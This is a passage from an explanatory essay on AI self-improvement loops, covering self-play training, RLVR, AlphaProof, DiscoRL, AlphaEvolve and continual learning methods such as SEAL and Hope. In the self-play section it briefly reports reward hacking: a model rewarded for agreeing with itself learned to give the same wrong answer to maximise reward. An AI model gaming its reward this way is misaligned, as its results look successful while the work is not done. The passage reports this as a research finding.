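One likely cause is that the majority vote became less reliable as the questions got harder. GPT-4o judged 79% of the Solver's majority answers to be right in the first round and 63% in the third. But Huang and colleagues found that this couldn't fully explain the decline. In a second check, with a different judge, the smallest model began to get worse when 71% of its majority answers were right, while the largest kept improving until only 49% were.

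In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran six methods of this kind, including Absolute Zero and R-Zero, for 15 rounds. All six improved, levelled off and then got worse. In one R-Zero run, accuracy peaked at 43% in round 4 and fell to 29% by round 15.

To see why, they trained a small language model on the problems and solutions from one round and measured how much harder the next round's were for it to predict. The difference fell to almost nothing one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. By then the model setting the problems was practising on material it could already produce, and its solutions became less varied. Stopping at that point avoided most of the decline, and adding outside problems chosen to resemble the model's failures gained a further 2.1 points.

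Strictly filtering the tasks a model trains on prevents the worst failures. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the output of Python programs, which the starting model did correctly 14% of the time. Accuracy rose to between 67% and 71% when the filter admitted only tasks whose programs ran and gave the same output twice. Without the filter, it fell below 1%, whichever reward they used. When the model was rewarded for agreement among its own answers, it learned to give the same wrong answer every time, which earned the maximum reward. When Python supplied the correct answers, the pool of training tasks filled up with programs whose output depended on chance.

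Filtered runs were stable but still levelled off, because the model ran out of new kinds of problem. *R-Diverse* (2026) traces part of this to questions that differ in wording but exercise the same skill. Absolute Zero already filters its tasks, and its performance still declined in Wang and colleagues' test, so correct answers alone don't keep a model improving.

The longest run of gains so far comes from formal mathematics. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave an LLM 3,323 problems in Lean. For each problem it hadn't solved, a second copy wrote an easier, related one for practice. A third copy, the Guide, scored these practice problems for relevance and clarity. Without the Guide, the problem-writer increasingly wrote long, convoluted statements, and over 80%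 of its problems ended in a string of alternatives joined by "or". With the Guide, the solver was still improving after 200 rounds. By then, this 7-billion-weight model had solved more of the problems than a 671-billion-weight model did with four attempts at each.

That comparison makes the small model look better than it is, because by then it had made 6.3 million attempts, about 1,900 per problem. People also chose the problems and refined the Guide's instructions after reading an earlier run's output. Bailey and colleagues estimate that the method would eventually solve 7% more problems than ordinary reinforcement learning but would still reach a limit.

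Other 2026 systems apply the same loop to long documents (*LongZero*), images (*MM-Zero*) and web search (*Dr. Zero*). Several of the most successful variants use material from outside the loop. *CompassPlay* (2026) outperforms Absolute Zero by rewarding tasks that push the solver towards an external set of reference problems. In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) also recommend adding new outside material and using a model that grows as the loop proceeds.

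Rounds in these loops are very short. One round of R-Zero trains the Solver for 15 steps, whereas pretraining a new model takes months. But as with AlphaZero, the model gets more practice while the training method stays the same, and so far people have made the improvements to the method. In Wang and colleagues' comparison on a 4-billion-weight model, R-Zero added 6.4 points to the starting score, R-Diverse added another 3.6 six months later, and their own method added 1.0 seven months after that. Three improvements are too few to establish a trend, and nearly all of this evidence comes from models far smaller than commercial ones. R-Zero's larger models lasted longer before declining, so a leading laboratory might get many more useful rounds.

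### Whether RLVR creates new ability

If RLVR only brings out what pretraining put there, then human text still sets the ceiling. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

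Consider two invented problems, where RLVR makes a model much better at A but costs it a rare solution to B:

| | Base model, 1 attempt | After RLVR, 1 attempt | Base model, 256 attempts | After RLVR, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 30% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Problem B | 2% | 0% | 99% | 0% |
| Average | 16% | 45% | almost 100% | 50% |

The trained model scores almost three times as high on one attempt, but the base model can solve twice as many problems given enough attempts. Yue and colleagues found this pattern across several model families and training algorithms. They concluded that the base model already contained all the reasoning paths the trained model used, and that training had narrowed the range of problems the model could solve.

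The result depends on how many attempts the model is allowed. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it would solve almost any problem. A proof that turns up once in a trillion tries is "present" only in a sense that has no practical use. When answers are short numbers, some of the successes in hundreds of attempts will also be lucky guesses.

Later in 2025, researchers at Nvidia replied with ProRL, arguing that earlier RLVR runs had been too short and too narrow. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. It learned to solve some problems that the starting model had failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weak. On some mathematics tests, where it had been strong, success over many attempts stayed the same or fell.

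Evidence from 2026 is also mixed. In the 15-round run by Wang and colleagues, the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts fell from a peak of 75% to 56% at the end, which is consistent with narrowing. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports higher pass@256 scores than the base model's in three model families. But in its method, the new ideas come from a teacher that guides the model on problems it can't yet solve, and RLVR then makes the new approach reliable.

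Both sides could be right about different kinds of training. RLVR can only reinforce a success that has already happened, so on a fixed set of problems it mostly makes rare successes common. When the problems get progressively harder, the skills learned from one can make the next solvable for the first time. Bailey and colleagues' practice problems seem to have worked this way, since the model trained on more of them as it got closer to solving each target. The quality of self-set problems therefore matters more than their number.

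Even if RLVR only brings out abilities a model already has, it would help an intelligence explosion. If it raises the success rate on a checkable task from 1 in 500 to 1 in 2, a laboratory gets 250 times as many solutions from the same compute. A gain this large can happen only once per skill, because the success rate can't exceed 100%.

### How far checked mathematics has gone

DeepMind's AlphaProof combined a pretrained language model with AlphaZero's method of learning from search. Another model translated about a million mathematics problems into tens of millions of Lean statements, and AlphaProof learned from the proofs that Lean accepted. For the hardest problems, it also generated variations and trained on them before trying again. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and a separate geometry program solved a fourth, giving them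 a combined score at the silver-medal level. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took days. The problems also had known answers, so the result didn't directly show whether such a system could go beyond human mathematics.

A much stronger test came in September 2026. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof, by an unreleased system, that the equations describing fluid motion can break down because a smooth flow can develop a singularity in a finite time. The question had been open for about 90 years and carries a prize of $1 million. By OpenAI's account, as reported in Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, around 10,000 agents worked on it at once and found the argument after 88 hours. Writing and checking a version in Lean took another 17 hours. If all the agents ran throughout, the search took about a century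 of agent time.

Independent confirmation of the proof is strong but incomplete. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the 166-page proof is technically correct. OpenAI also published the Lean version, so outsiders can run the check. Lean confirms that the conclusion follows from the definitions, but people still have to confirm that those definitions express the original problem. Credit for the proof is also disputed. Howlett's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports rumours among mathematicians about the proof's origins, which OpenAI denies.

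The proof is hard to reconcile with a strict text ceiling, since nobody had written down a solution for the model to imitate. It is weaker evidence that AI can go far beyond human knowledge, because the agents could consult stored material from the internet and human mathematicians were already getting close to an answer. It is also unclear how much of the success came from pretraining, reinforcement learning or the size of the search.

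### What a program can't check

Mathematicians have so far learned little from the proof. "The paper is not written for humans", the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano told NPR. Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but not whether it explains anything, suggests further questions or establishes a result worth proving. A model trained only on Lean's checks therefore gets no reward for these other qualities.

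AI research has a similar divide. A program can measure whether code runs faster, and an expensive training run can show whether a gain in a small model holds at a larger scale. But no program can determine which questions are worth an experiment, or whether a higher test score reflects an ability that matters. Huang and colleagues likewise expect R-Zero to work only where answers are objectively right or wrong.

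An LLM could act as the judge instead. Bailey and colleagues' Guide assessed something close to mathematical taste, and it remained useful for 200 rounds. But the Guide judged practice problems, and Lean still checked every proof. Without such a check, a model can learn to satisfy the judge without getting better, as happened when Pu and colleagues removed the filter and rewarded agreement.

Models might also learn judgement from results. A model could predict which of two experiments will do better and earn a reward if the results show it was right. Training could start with laboratories' existing records of past experiments. After that, each new example requires running an experiment, so this kind of practice can't be nearly as fast as practice on programming tasks that a model sets itself.

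RLVR is therefore likely to improve AI's ability to code and prove theorems much faster than its ability to choose research directions. Choosing well matters most when compute is scarce. Suppose a laboratory has ten ideas, only one of which works, and testing each idea takes all its chips for a month. Testing them in random order takes five and a half months on average to find the one that works, however quickly AI writes the code. A researcher who could rule out five of the bad ideas in advance would cut the average to three months.

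## DiscoRL and learning rules discovered by machine

Self-play made AlphaZero better at Go but not better at learning, because people had fixed its learning rule in advance. DiscoRL, a Google DeepMind method published in *Nature* in 2025, finds a new rule for reinforcement learning by training a network to act as the rule. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) suggest that automated methods may lead the design of such rules in future. AI would then be improving the method of learning, as Good's loop requires.

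### How a network becomes a learning rule

A reinforcement-learning rule usually fixes what an agent (here, a network that plays a game) has to predict. DQN, a standard rule that DeepMind published in 2015, trains the agent to predict the future reward from each possible action. People chose this quantity and the method for correcting each prediction, which moves it towards the reward the agent has just received plus the agent's prediction for the next position.

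A DiscoRL agent outputs a probability for each action and a long list of other numbers that have no assigned meaning. A second network, the meta-network, takes in the agent's actions, rewards and outputs, and produces a target for each output. The agent's weights then change so that its outputs move closer to those targets. The meta-network is therefore the learning rule, and training it works like this:

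1. The rule starts with random weights, so its targets are useless at first.
2. A large population of agents plays, each in its own game, and all of them learn by the same rule.
3. The system estimates how well the agents perform after their updates.
4. It works back through the updates to calculate how a small change to each of the rule's weights would have affected the reward. The result is called the meta-gradient.
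5. It adjusts the rule in the direction that raises the reward, and the agents carry on learning under the new version.

With θ for an agent's weights, η for the rule's weights, and a and b for step sizes, the two levels of learning are

θ ← θ − a × slope in θ of distance(agent's outputs, targets set by η)

η ← η + b × slope in η of the reward that the updated agents earn

Ordinary reinforcement learning has only the first line, with targets that people designed. DiscoRL adds the second line. If a slightly higher target for one output would have led the agents to score better later, the rule changes to set that target higher, whatever the output represents.

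*GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026), a later experiment with the same procedure, reports that DiscoRL replaced each agent after 20 to 200 million steps of play, so the rule had to work for agents early in training as well as experienced ones. Some of the unlabelled outputs came to predict large rewards and how uncertain the agent would be about its later moves.

The idea has a long history. In 2016, DeepMind researchers trained a small recurrent network to act as an optimiser. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) described a rule learned entirely in toy environments, and agents using it made some progress on Atari games.

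### From 57 games to 103

The first large discovery run used 57 Atari video games and produced a rule called Disco57. According to notes on the *Nature* paper *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), Disco57 scored 13.86 on Atari, higher than earlier human-designed rules. The score is the average of the middle half of the results, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human tester's level.

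Oh and colleagues tested the rule on two collections it had not seen, ProcGen (games with randomly varied levels) and DMLab-30 (three-dimensional tasks). New agents started from scratch each time, so only the rule carried over, not any skill at Atari. The rule performed well on both collections, even though their images and available actions were very different from Atari's. They then added both collections to the training set, which brought the number of environments to 103 and produced a stronger rule, Disco103. They also tried both rules on three further games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. They found that discovery worked better with more environments, more varied and complex ones, and more total experience.

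Gathering that experience takes a lot of computation. According to Gaspard, Disco57 reached its best form after about 600 million steps in each game, or 34 billion in total. Discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 TPU cores, equivalent to about 14 years on one core. A laboratory can reuse a rule once it has been discovered, but each new attempt at discovery on this scale takes as much computation again.

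Disco103 also doesn't beat human-designed rules on every task. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, tested it on small, simple games. It beat DQN by 0.94 to 0.77 at keeping a bouncing ball in play, but lost by 0.73 to 0.96 on a tracking task. In another game, Luo reversed the controls halfway through. DQN recovered slightly better than Disco103 when both had equally large stores of past experience to relearn from, though Disco103 led by 0.52 on the measure used when the stores differed in size. Gaspard compared the two rules on six human-designed games, using small agents, and Disco103 won on two. Neither study contradicts the Atari record, which came from much larger agents, but they make it risky to judge a learning rule by one benchmark score.

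### Training games made by machine

DiscoRL still needs games that people designed. Gaspard's GREMLIN experiment replaced them with games made from random networks. One network turns the current state and the player's action into the next state. A second selects one action for each state, and the agent loses reward whenever it takes a different one. A third scores the states the agent reaches. Gaspard kept only games in which a standard learner did better than simple strategies, such as repeating one action, and used sixteen of them to train a new learning rule, starting from random weights.

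On these sixteen games, new agents that learned by the finished rule closed about 90% or more of the gap between random play and DQN. They did equally well on four generated games that the rule hadn't seen. On six human-designed games, the rule beat its untrained version every time but never matched DQN. In Acrobot, where a jointed arm has to build up momentum to reach its goal, agents trained for 500,000 steps almost always failed, though four out of five had learned the task after 4 million. The generated games give a reward at every step, so they probably offered little practice with delayed results.

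This was a single run with less than 1% of the experience used for Disco57, so a larger run might do much better. The run still shows that discovery can start without human-designed games. Achieving variety is harder, as it was for language models that generated their own problems.

### AlphaEvolve and the savings at Google

AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) searches for better methods by having an LLM rewrite programs. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a second program to score the results. AlphaEvolve then picks an earlier version from a database and shows it to the LLM together with other versions and their scores. The LLM proposes an edit. The scoring program runs the edited version on easy tests first, to reject bad ideas with little computation, and the result goes back into the database. AlphaEvolve keeps different kinds of program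 in the database because the one with the best score may not lead to further improvements.

In one case, AlphaEvolve edited a learning procedure that searched for faster ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers). Over 15 edits, it changed the procedure's optimiser, starting values and loss. The improved procedure found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best for such matrices was 49, from a method published in 1969.

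Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that a scheduling rule the system found recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide compute. The 1% cut in LLM training time mentioned earlier came from speeding up one matrix operation in Gemini, Google's LLM, by 23%. That operation must therefore have taken up about 5% of training time, which is the most that speeding it up could ever save. The saving in labour was larger, because this kind of optimisation had taken experts weeks and now took days of automated experiments.

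A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes the system as a regular tool for designing the company's AI chips. In two days, AlphaEvolve found better rules for managing a cache (a small, fast memory), which had previously taken people months. Google opened the system to all its cloud customers in July 2026, as Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) announced in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*. The payments company Klarna, an early commercial user, used it to double the training speed of one of its largest transformers.

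All these figures come from Google, which sells the product. Klarna's doubling and Gemini's 1% also come from different kinds of task. Still, one would expect a gap in this direction if Google's engineers had already made most of the easy improvements to Gemini.

### What each system can change

| | DiscoRL | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The weights of a rule for reinforcement learning | Any code that a person marks, including learning rules and chip circuits |
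| Where new versions come from | Small steps along the meta-gradient | Edits by an LLM |
| What people supply | Games with scores, the agents' design and the discovery procedure | A first program, a scoring program and often expert advice |
| Length of a search | 60 hours for Disco103 | Often days, with seconds to hours for each test |
| Form of the result | A network that is hard to interpret | Code that people can read |

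AlphaEvolve has a wider scope than DiscoRL, but it relies on an LLM trained on human text. Some of its edits are ones an expert would ordinarily suggest. In an illustrative example from Novikov and colleagues, the LLM replaces a common optimiser with a well-known variant and adds layers to the network. Users often add their own knowledge. For example, the setup in *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) includes expert-guided instructions for the task. DiscoRL starts without any of this knowledge, so it could find a rule unlike anything in the literature, but it can't draw on ideas that are already published.

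AlphaEvolve and DiscoRL both need an automatic score. AlphaEvolve can't work on problems that require manual experiments, and DiscoRL can't learn from a game without rewards. So neither could take over choosing research directions, and DiscoRL doesn't bring forward the date when AI can do AI research in general.

### Whether one discovery speeds up the next

DiscoRL as published isn't recursive. Luo points out that Disco103's weights stay fixed after discovery. The rule has a memory that builds up while an agent learns, and without it the rule works over a much narrower range of reward sizes. But this memory helps that agent learn without producing a better rule. A better rule for game-playing agents also doesn't directly improve the procedure that discovers rules, because that procedure isn't a game-playing agent.

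A better rule could still reduce the work of discovery, most of which is training agents. In GREMLIN, training took 182 million of the 225 million steps, and measuring the agents' performance took the rest. If an existing rule let the agents learn as much in 20% fewer steps, the whole search would need about 16% fewer. None of these experiments tested this. Gaspard started from random weights, although Disco103 was freely available, because the aim was to find out what could be learned from the generated games.

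Laboratories train LLMs with human-designed rules such as GRPO, and a discovered rule that worked better might also produce an LLM that was better at research. Finding such a rule would be difficult because the meta-gradient has to be calculated back through the updates of the network being trained. Oh and colleagues needed several special techniques to do this for game-playing agents, and leading LLMs are far larger.

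AlphaEvolve does have a feedback loop. It reduced the training time of Gemini, which writes AlphaEvolve's edits, and Novikov and colleagues found that the system works better with stronger LLMs. But the effect is tiny. By the relationship that Kaplan and colleagues measured, 1% more training compute lowers an LLM's prediction error by only about 0.05%. The loop also takes months, compared with days for the search, because AlphaEvolve gains nothing until Google has trained a new Gemini. The time saved for engineers probably matters more, since it speeds up research straight away.

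Within a single problem, AlphaEvolve can build on its own results more quickly. For many of the mathematical problems, each new search program started from the best answer so far and had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. Early programs made large gains and later ones were better at fine adjustments, but the LLM that wrote them stayed the same.

Other researchers work on the system that makes the improvements. *SEIS* (2026) distinguishes AlphaEvolve, which evolves programs, from the Darwin Gödel Machine, which evolves the coding agent that makes the changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine is more directly recursive, but it is close to the case that Ord expects to stall, in which an agent redesigns its scaffold around an unchanged model. *DiscoGen* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead generates algorithm-discovery tasks in fields from language modelling to computer vision.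 A system that trained on many such tasks might get faster at discovery.

In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) survey 1,250 papers and conclude that nearly all of them study bounded improvement, in which a system gets better by a fixed outside standard. They reserve the term open-ended for systems that also change the standard. This distinction does not determine whether a loop accelerates. A system that kept making its own training cheaper could speed up enormously even if its standard, the cost of training, never changed.

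### A recursive loop that slows down

Suppose a laboratory uses each discovered rule to train the agents in its next search. Every new rule makes training 20% cheaper, but each further 20% takes twice as many trials to find. The number of chips is fixed, and the first search takes 1,000 trials and 100 days:

| Round | Trials needed | Cost of each trial | Time with feedback | Time without feedback |
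|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100% | 100 days | 100 days |
| 2 | 2,000 | 80% | 160 days | 200 days |
| 3 | 4,000 | 64% | 256 days | 400 days |
| 4 | 8,000 | 51% | 410 days | 800 days |
| 5 | 16,000 | 41% | 655 days | 1,600 days |

After five rounds, training takes about a third as much compute as it did at the start. The laboratory reaches this point in about 1,580 days, compared with 3,100 if it had kept using the original rule in its searches. The loop is therefore recursive, and the feedback has saved about half the time. But each round takes 60% longer than the one before, because it needs twice as many trials, each using 80% as much compute.

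The rounds would get shorter only if the number of trials grew by less than 25% each round, since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. If it grew by 10%, the first three rounds would take 100, 88 and 77 days. In the growth equation, the loop in the table has returns to research of only about 0.32, because each doubling of search makes training 1.25 times as efficient, which is about a third of a doubling.

Nobody knows which of these cases is closer to real rule discovery. The step from Disco57 to Disco103 is a single improvement, and it used nearly twice as many environments, so it doesn't show how quickly new rules get harder to find. Google DeepMind's 2026 update lists further savings in chips, storage and software but gives no second figure for Gemini's training time.

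A laboratory could test this by using one discovered rule to train the agents in the search for a second, using the second in the search for a third, and comparing the compute needed for each improvement of the same size. GREMLIN's discovery run took about 616 GPU-hours, less than four days on eight chips, so even a university could afford a small version of this test.

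## Models that keep learning after deployment

DiscoRL's learning rules stop changing when the search for them ends, as an LLM's weights do before release. With continual learning, a system would keep learning from new experience while people use it, and retain what it learned. This could shorten the rounds of an intelligence explosion and let thousands of copies of an AI pool their experience.

### Why released models stop learning

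An LLM can learn within a conversation. For example, it can use a new term after a user explains it. But the explanation doesn't change the model's weights, so it isn't available in the next conversation or to other copies of the model. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares this to anterograde amnesia, a condition in which people keep their old memories but can't form new ones.

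The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel considers the lack of learning after deployment a major obstacle to AI that can do most human work. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he describes writing essays with an LLM. Its first suggestions are bad, and they improve after he rewrites a few paragraphs, but the improvement is lost by the next session. Written notes help only a little. The programming agent Claude Code shortens long sessions into summaries, and Patel found that it would then often undo a hard-won improvement because the summary left out the reason for it. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by letting each student make one attempt and then handing written advice to the next student.

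An automated AI researcher would have the same problem. It might spend a week finding out why a training run fails, then leave a note for the next copy, but that copy would lack the judgement the first one gained from the work. To make the lesson permanent, developers have to turn it into training data, train again and release a new model.

Developers can't simply leave training switched on after deployment. The same weights store many skills, so an adjustment that improves one can damage others, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Someone also has to choose which parts of a long work record are worth learning from. A model that changes every day needs constant retesting. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) points out that many methods for evaluating models and controlling their behaviour assume a single, unchanging base model.

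### What continual learning would change in the loop

With continual learning, a deployed model could gain a new skill without months of waiting for its successor. A copy that found a better way to debug experiments on Monday could pass the skill to the other copies on Tuesday. A new architecture would usually still need its own training run, because the old weights were trained for the old network. Continual learning would therefore shorten rounds of improvement in knowledge and skill much more than rounds that replace the network. Both kinds of round would still have to last long enough for testing.

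Practice at AI research could help an LLM design a better learning method, which practice at Go never did for AlphaZero. Experience in medicine or accounting would contribute much less to this kind of self-improvement.

Continual learning would also provide a source of data that, unlike human text, grows with the number of copies at work.

### SEAL

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained an LLM at MIT to write its own study notes and learn from them. Their method, SEAL, has two loops, one inside the other:

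1. The model reads a new passage and writes a list of its implications, called a self-edit.
2. A copy of the model trains on the passage and the self-edit, which changes a small set of added weights.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The original model trains on the self-edits that led to the best answers, so it becomes more likely to write useful ones.

With θ for the model's weights, the inner loop is

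θ′ = θ after training on the self-edit

and the basic reward for the outer loop is

reward = 1 if θ′ does better than θ on the task, otherwise 0

When the model learned from passages, only the best of several self-edits earned the reward. The inner loop teaches the model about one passage, while the outer loop improves how the model learns from later ones.

Zweiger and colleagues tested SEAL with Qwen2.5-7B on short factual passages. They updated the model either on one passage at a time or on 200 passages together, and then asked questions about them:

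| Training material | Correct, one passage | Correct, 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passages alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passages and the untrained model's notes | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passages and GPT-4.1's notes | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passages and SEAL's notes | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passages alone achieved almost nothing, although the model could answer the questions well when given the text. Rewriting the material as notes made the facts much easier to learn. Training the model to write better notes then added 7.3 points with one passage, but only 2.8 with 200. On single passages, the model's notes overtook GPT-4.1's after two rounds of this training, and further rounds brought smaller gains.

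A second experiment used a model with 1 billion weights and simplified ARC puzzles. In each self-edit, the model chose how to vary the examples, such as by rotating a grid, and chose settings such as the size of each training step. On eight new puzzles, 72.5% of SEAL's self-edits led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before the outer loop trained the model. A configuration designed by people scored 100%, but Zweiger and colleagues had selected puzzles that such a configuration could solve. The result shows that the model could learn to use the available tools, but not that it could invent better ones.

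In another SEAL test, the model was updated after each passage in a series. Its scores on earlier passages fell gradually but didn't collapse. SEAL had no mechanism to prevent forgetting, so the result is a baseline for later methods and doesn't show that forgetting is unavoidable. The test with 200 passages suggests that collecting material and training on it together may be safer than making one update after another.

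Testing each self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds, because the system had to train and question a separate copy of the model. Two rounds with 50 passages and five self-edits per passage would take about four to six hours if the tests ran one at a time. SEAL also needs questions with known answers, and most experience at work doesn't come with them. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write the questions itself while it can still see the passage. But a model that misunderstood the passage might write questions that reward the same misunderstanding.

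People also designed most of SEAL's learning method. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a self-edit could be any code that changes the model or the software around it, but both SEAL and this follow-up use a fixed update procedure and let the model choose only its training data and settings. The follow-up uses a newer model, Qwen3-8B, and searches over strategies for writing self-edits, while SEAL uses a fixed template.

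### Nested Learning and Hope

SEAL adds a training procedure to an ordinary transformer. Behrouz and colleagues at Google instead redesigned the network so that different parts learn at different speeds. They describe a transformer as having only the two extremes: attention that takes in each new token immediately, and weights that hold long-term knowledge and never change after training.

Their model, Hope, adds update speeds in between. One part, the continuum memory system, is a chain of blocks that update at different intervals. For example, one block might change every hundred tokens, the next every ten thousand and a third every million. Faster blocks adapt quickly but soon overwrite what they learned, while slower blocks keep knowledge longer. If a fast block loses something, it may be able to recover part of it from a slower one.

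Hope's other main part is a smaller memory that helps determine its own updates. Leaving out one term, each update is

new memory = α × old memory − η × correction

Here α controls how much of the old memory to keep, and η controls how large a change to make. In ordinary training, people set such values in advance. Hope calculates both values, and the targets its memory should move towards, from the text it is reading, so parts of its rule keep changing, unlike DiscoRL's finished rules. People still chose the form of the equation, and ordinary training sets the memory's starting values.

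Behrouz and colleagues tested Hope on learning a new language, answering questions about new documents, finding details in long texts, and standard language modelling. They also tested whether models could learn new categories of text over time without losing the old ones, using requests to a virtual assistant, banking questions and encyclopedia entries. Hope was more accurate on all three sets of texts than the other methods compared, including one that learned only from examples in its context window.

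These results are promising, but the tasks are small and well defined, and Behrouz and colleagues call their designs proofs of concept. Sorting banking questions into categories requires learning far less than a year of AI research would. Behrouz and Mirrokni say in *Introducing Nested Learning* (2025) that the approach aims to reduce or even completely avoid forgetting, but these tests can't establish that it does so in a model used for a long time.

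Laboratories might not need to pretrain a Hope model from scratch, because its memory blocks can start with weights from an existing transformer. Behrouz and colleagues converted pretrained models this way. If the method works for large LLMs, even changing architecture could take less time than a full training run.

### Faster updates in 2026

Steven Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) that training on human behaviour can't produce a continual learner. One commenter disputed his wider doubts about LLMs by pointing to Doc-to-LoRA, which Sakana AI presented in February 2026. Doc-to-LoRA trains a second network to take new material as input and output a small set of added weights for the LLM. This approximates the result of thousands of training steps without running them. A method like this could make updates far quicker than in SEAL, which has to train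 on each self-edit.

Speed is only part of the problem. The added weights can hold only a limited amount of information, and the network that produces them learned its task beforehand. Byrnes doesn't think Doc-to-LoRA qualifies as real continual learning, by which he means the ability to keep building new understanding on earlier understanding for years. None of the systems described here has demonstrated that ability.

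### Ten thousand copies at work

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now leads the company Safe Superintelligence, described a possible continual learner on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025. He imagines something like a "superintelligent 15-year-old" that knows little at first but learns quickly. Deployment would include a period of trial and error in which copies learned to be programmers or doctors.

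Patel argues that if the copies could merge what they learned, one model would soon be able to do every job in the economy, even if nobody improved its learning algorithm. He calls this a broadly deployed intelligence explosion. It differs from Good's loop, in which AI has to produce better AI. When Patel asked about it, Sutskever said very rapid economic growth was possible but its speed was hard to predict, because the world is large and its parts move at different speeds.

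If 10,000 copies of a model each worked eight hours a day, they would gather 80,000 hours of experience daily, or 40 working years of 2,000 hours. Not every hour would teach something new, because many copies would meet the same problems. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel expects the first thousand AI consultants to learn a great deal and the next thousand less, and he suspects the gains follow a power law.

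He doesn't suggest an exponent. If useful experience grew with the square root of the number of copies, 10,000 copies doing the same job would learn as much as 100 copies with no overlap:

| How much the experience overlaps | Useful hours a day | Working years |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | 80,000 | 40 |
| 100 different jobs, with overlap only within each job | 8,000 | 4 |
| One job, with overlap among all copies | 800 | 0.4 |

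The variety of jobs the copies do therefore matters as much as the number of copies. If they all did the same job, a hundred times as many copies would provide only ten times as much useful experience.

Sample efficiency, or how much a model learns from each hour of experience, also matters. According to one reply to Patel's December essay, an AI might need a thousand times as much data as a person to learn a skill, but tens of thousands of copies would probably make up for this. At that ratio, if the experience of 10,000 copies did not overlap, their 80,000 hours a day would equal 80 hours of human learning, or two working weeks. If useful experience grew only with the square root of the number of copies, they would gain 800 useful hours a day, equal to 48 minutes of human learning. To match one person working eight hours a day at the same job, the copies' useful experience would have to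 grow at least with the 0.75th power of their number.

Scarce compute would also limit learning in AI research, since 10,000 copies of a model that share enough chips for 100 experiments a day can't get 10,000 independent results a day. Hospitals and companies might not let an AI developer train a shared model on their records.

Copies could combine their experience by writing to a shared store of notes, or one model could train on records from all of them. According to Patel, the AI researcher Beren Millidge has suggested that specialised agents could bring their learning back to a central "hive mind" model, which would train on it in batches. This would fit SEAL's results better than having every copy permanently update itself whenever it learned something.

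Sharing would also spread mistakes. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* warns that goals and values could pass between copies through shared memory or online learning. A false belief about which experiments work could spread the same way and go unnoticed because every copy shared it, as happened with KataGo's blind spot.

### Whether imitation can produce a continual learner

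A larger context window helps a model keep track of new information, but Byrnes doubts that it can give the model new ways to understand the world. His examples of real continual learning are AlphaZero's changes over a million games and a person's development over a 20-year career.

Byrnes's main argument uses an agent that learns the Atari game Breakout with DQN, starting from random weights and improving over a million updates. Suppose a transformer is trained on the whole process to predict the agent's next move, and developers then freeze its weights and let it play. The transformer may copy the moves it saw at each stage, but to go on learning as the DQN agent would, it would have to reproduce the effects of the agent's weight updates without changing its own weights. Byrnes thinks this is impossible in practice over millions of steps, because each update depends on the ones before it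 and the practical way to find out what a learning algorithm will become is to run it.

He applies the same reasoning to people. An LLM may imitate a person as they are today, or as they would be after another month of learning an established subject. But he doesn't think it can imitate the process by which that person creates a new field over several years.

Byrnes argues that an LLM can't make up for a lack of weight updates by writing notes to itself. He imagines an LLM that has never seen linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, and is given several textbooks on the subject but no weight updates. He predicts that it couldn't extend the field, because it would have to make sense of the unfamiliar concepts again each time it produced a word, and its notes would be more text that it didn't understand. A person would also struggle at first, but each concept would become familiar and make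 the next one easier.

The commenter who raised this objection agreed that current LLMs would fail, but thought a future model might learn to write explanations it could quickly understand, with reinforcement learning rewarding the ones that helped. The model also keeps internal results from earlier text, which could partly substitute for changed weights. Nobody had run the experiment when the two debated it.

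Another commenter argued that the problem is the transformer rather than imitation. A transformer's fixed number of layers limits how many sequential steps it can do before producing a word. A network with a suitable running memory might learn to carry a learning process forward, although nobody yet knows how to train one. This correction seems fair and makes Byrnes's conclusion depend more on architecture than his title suggests.

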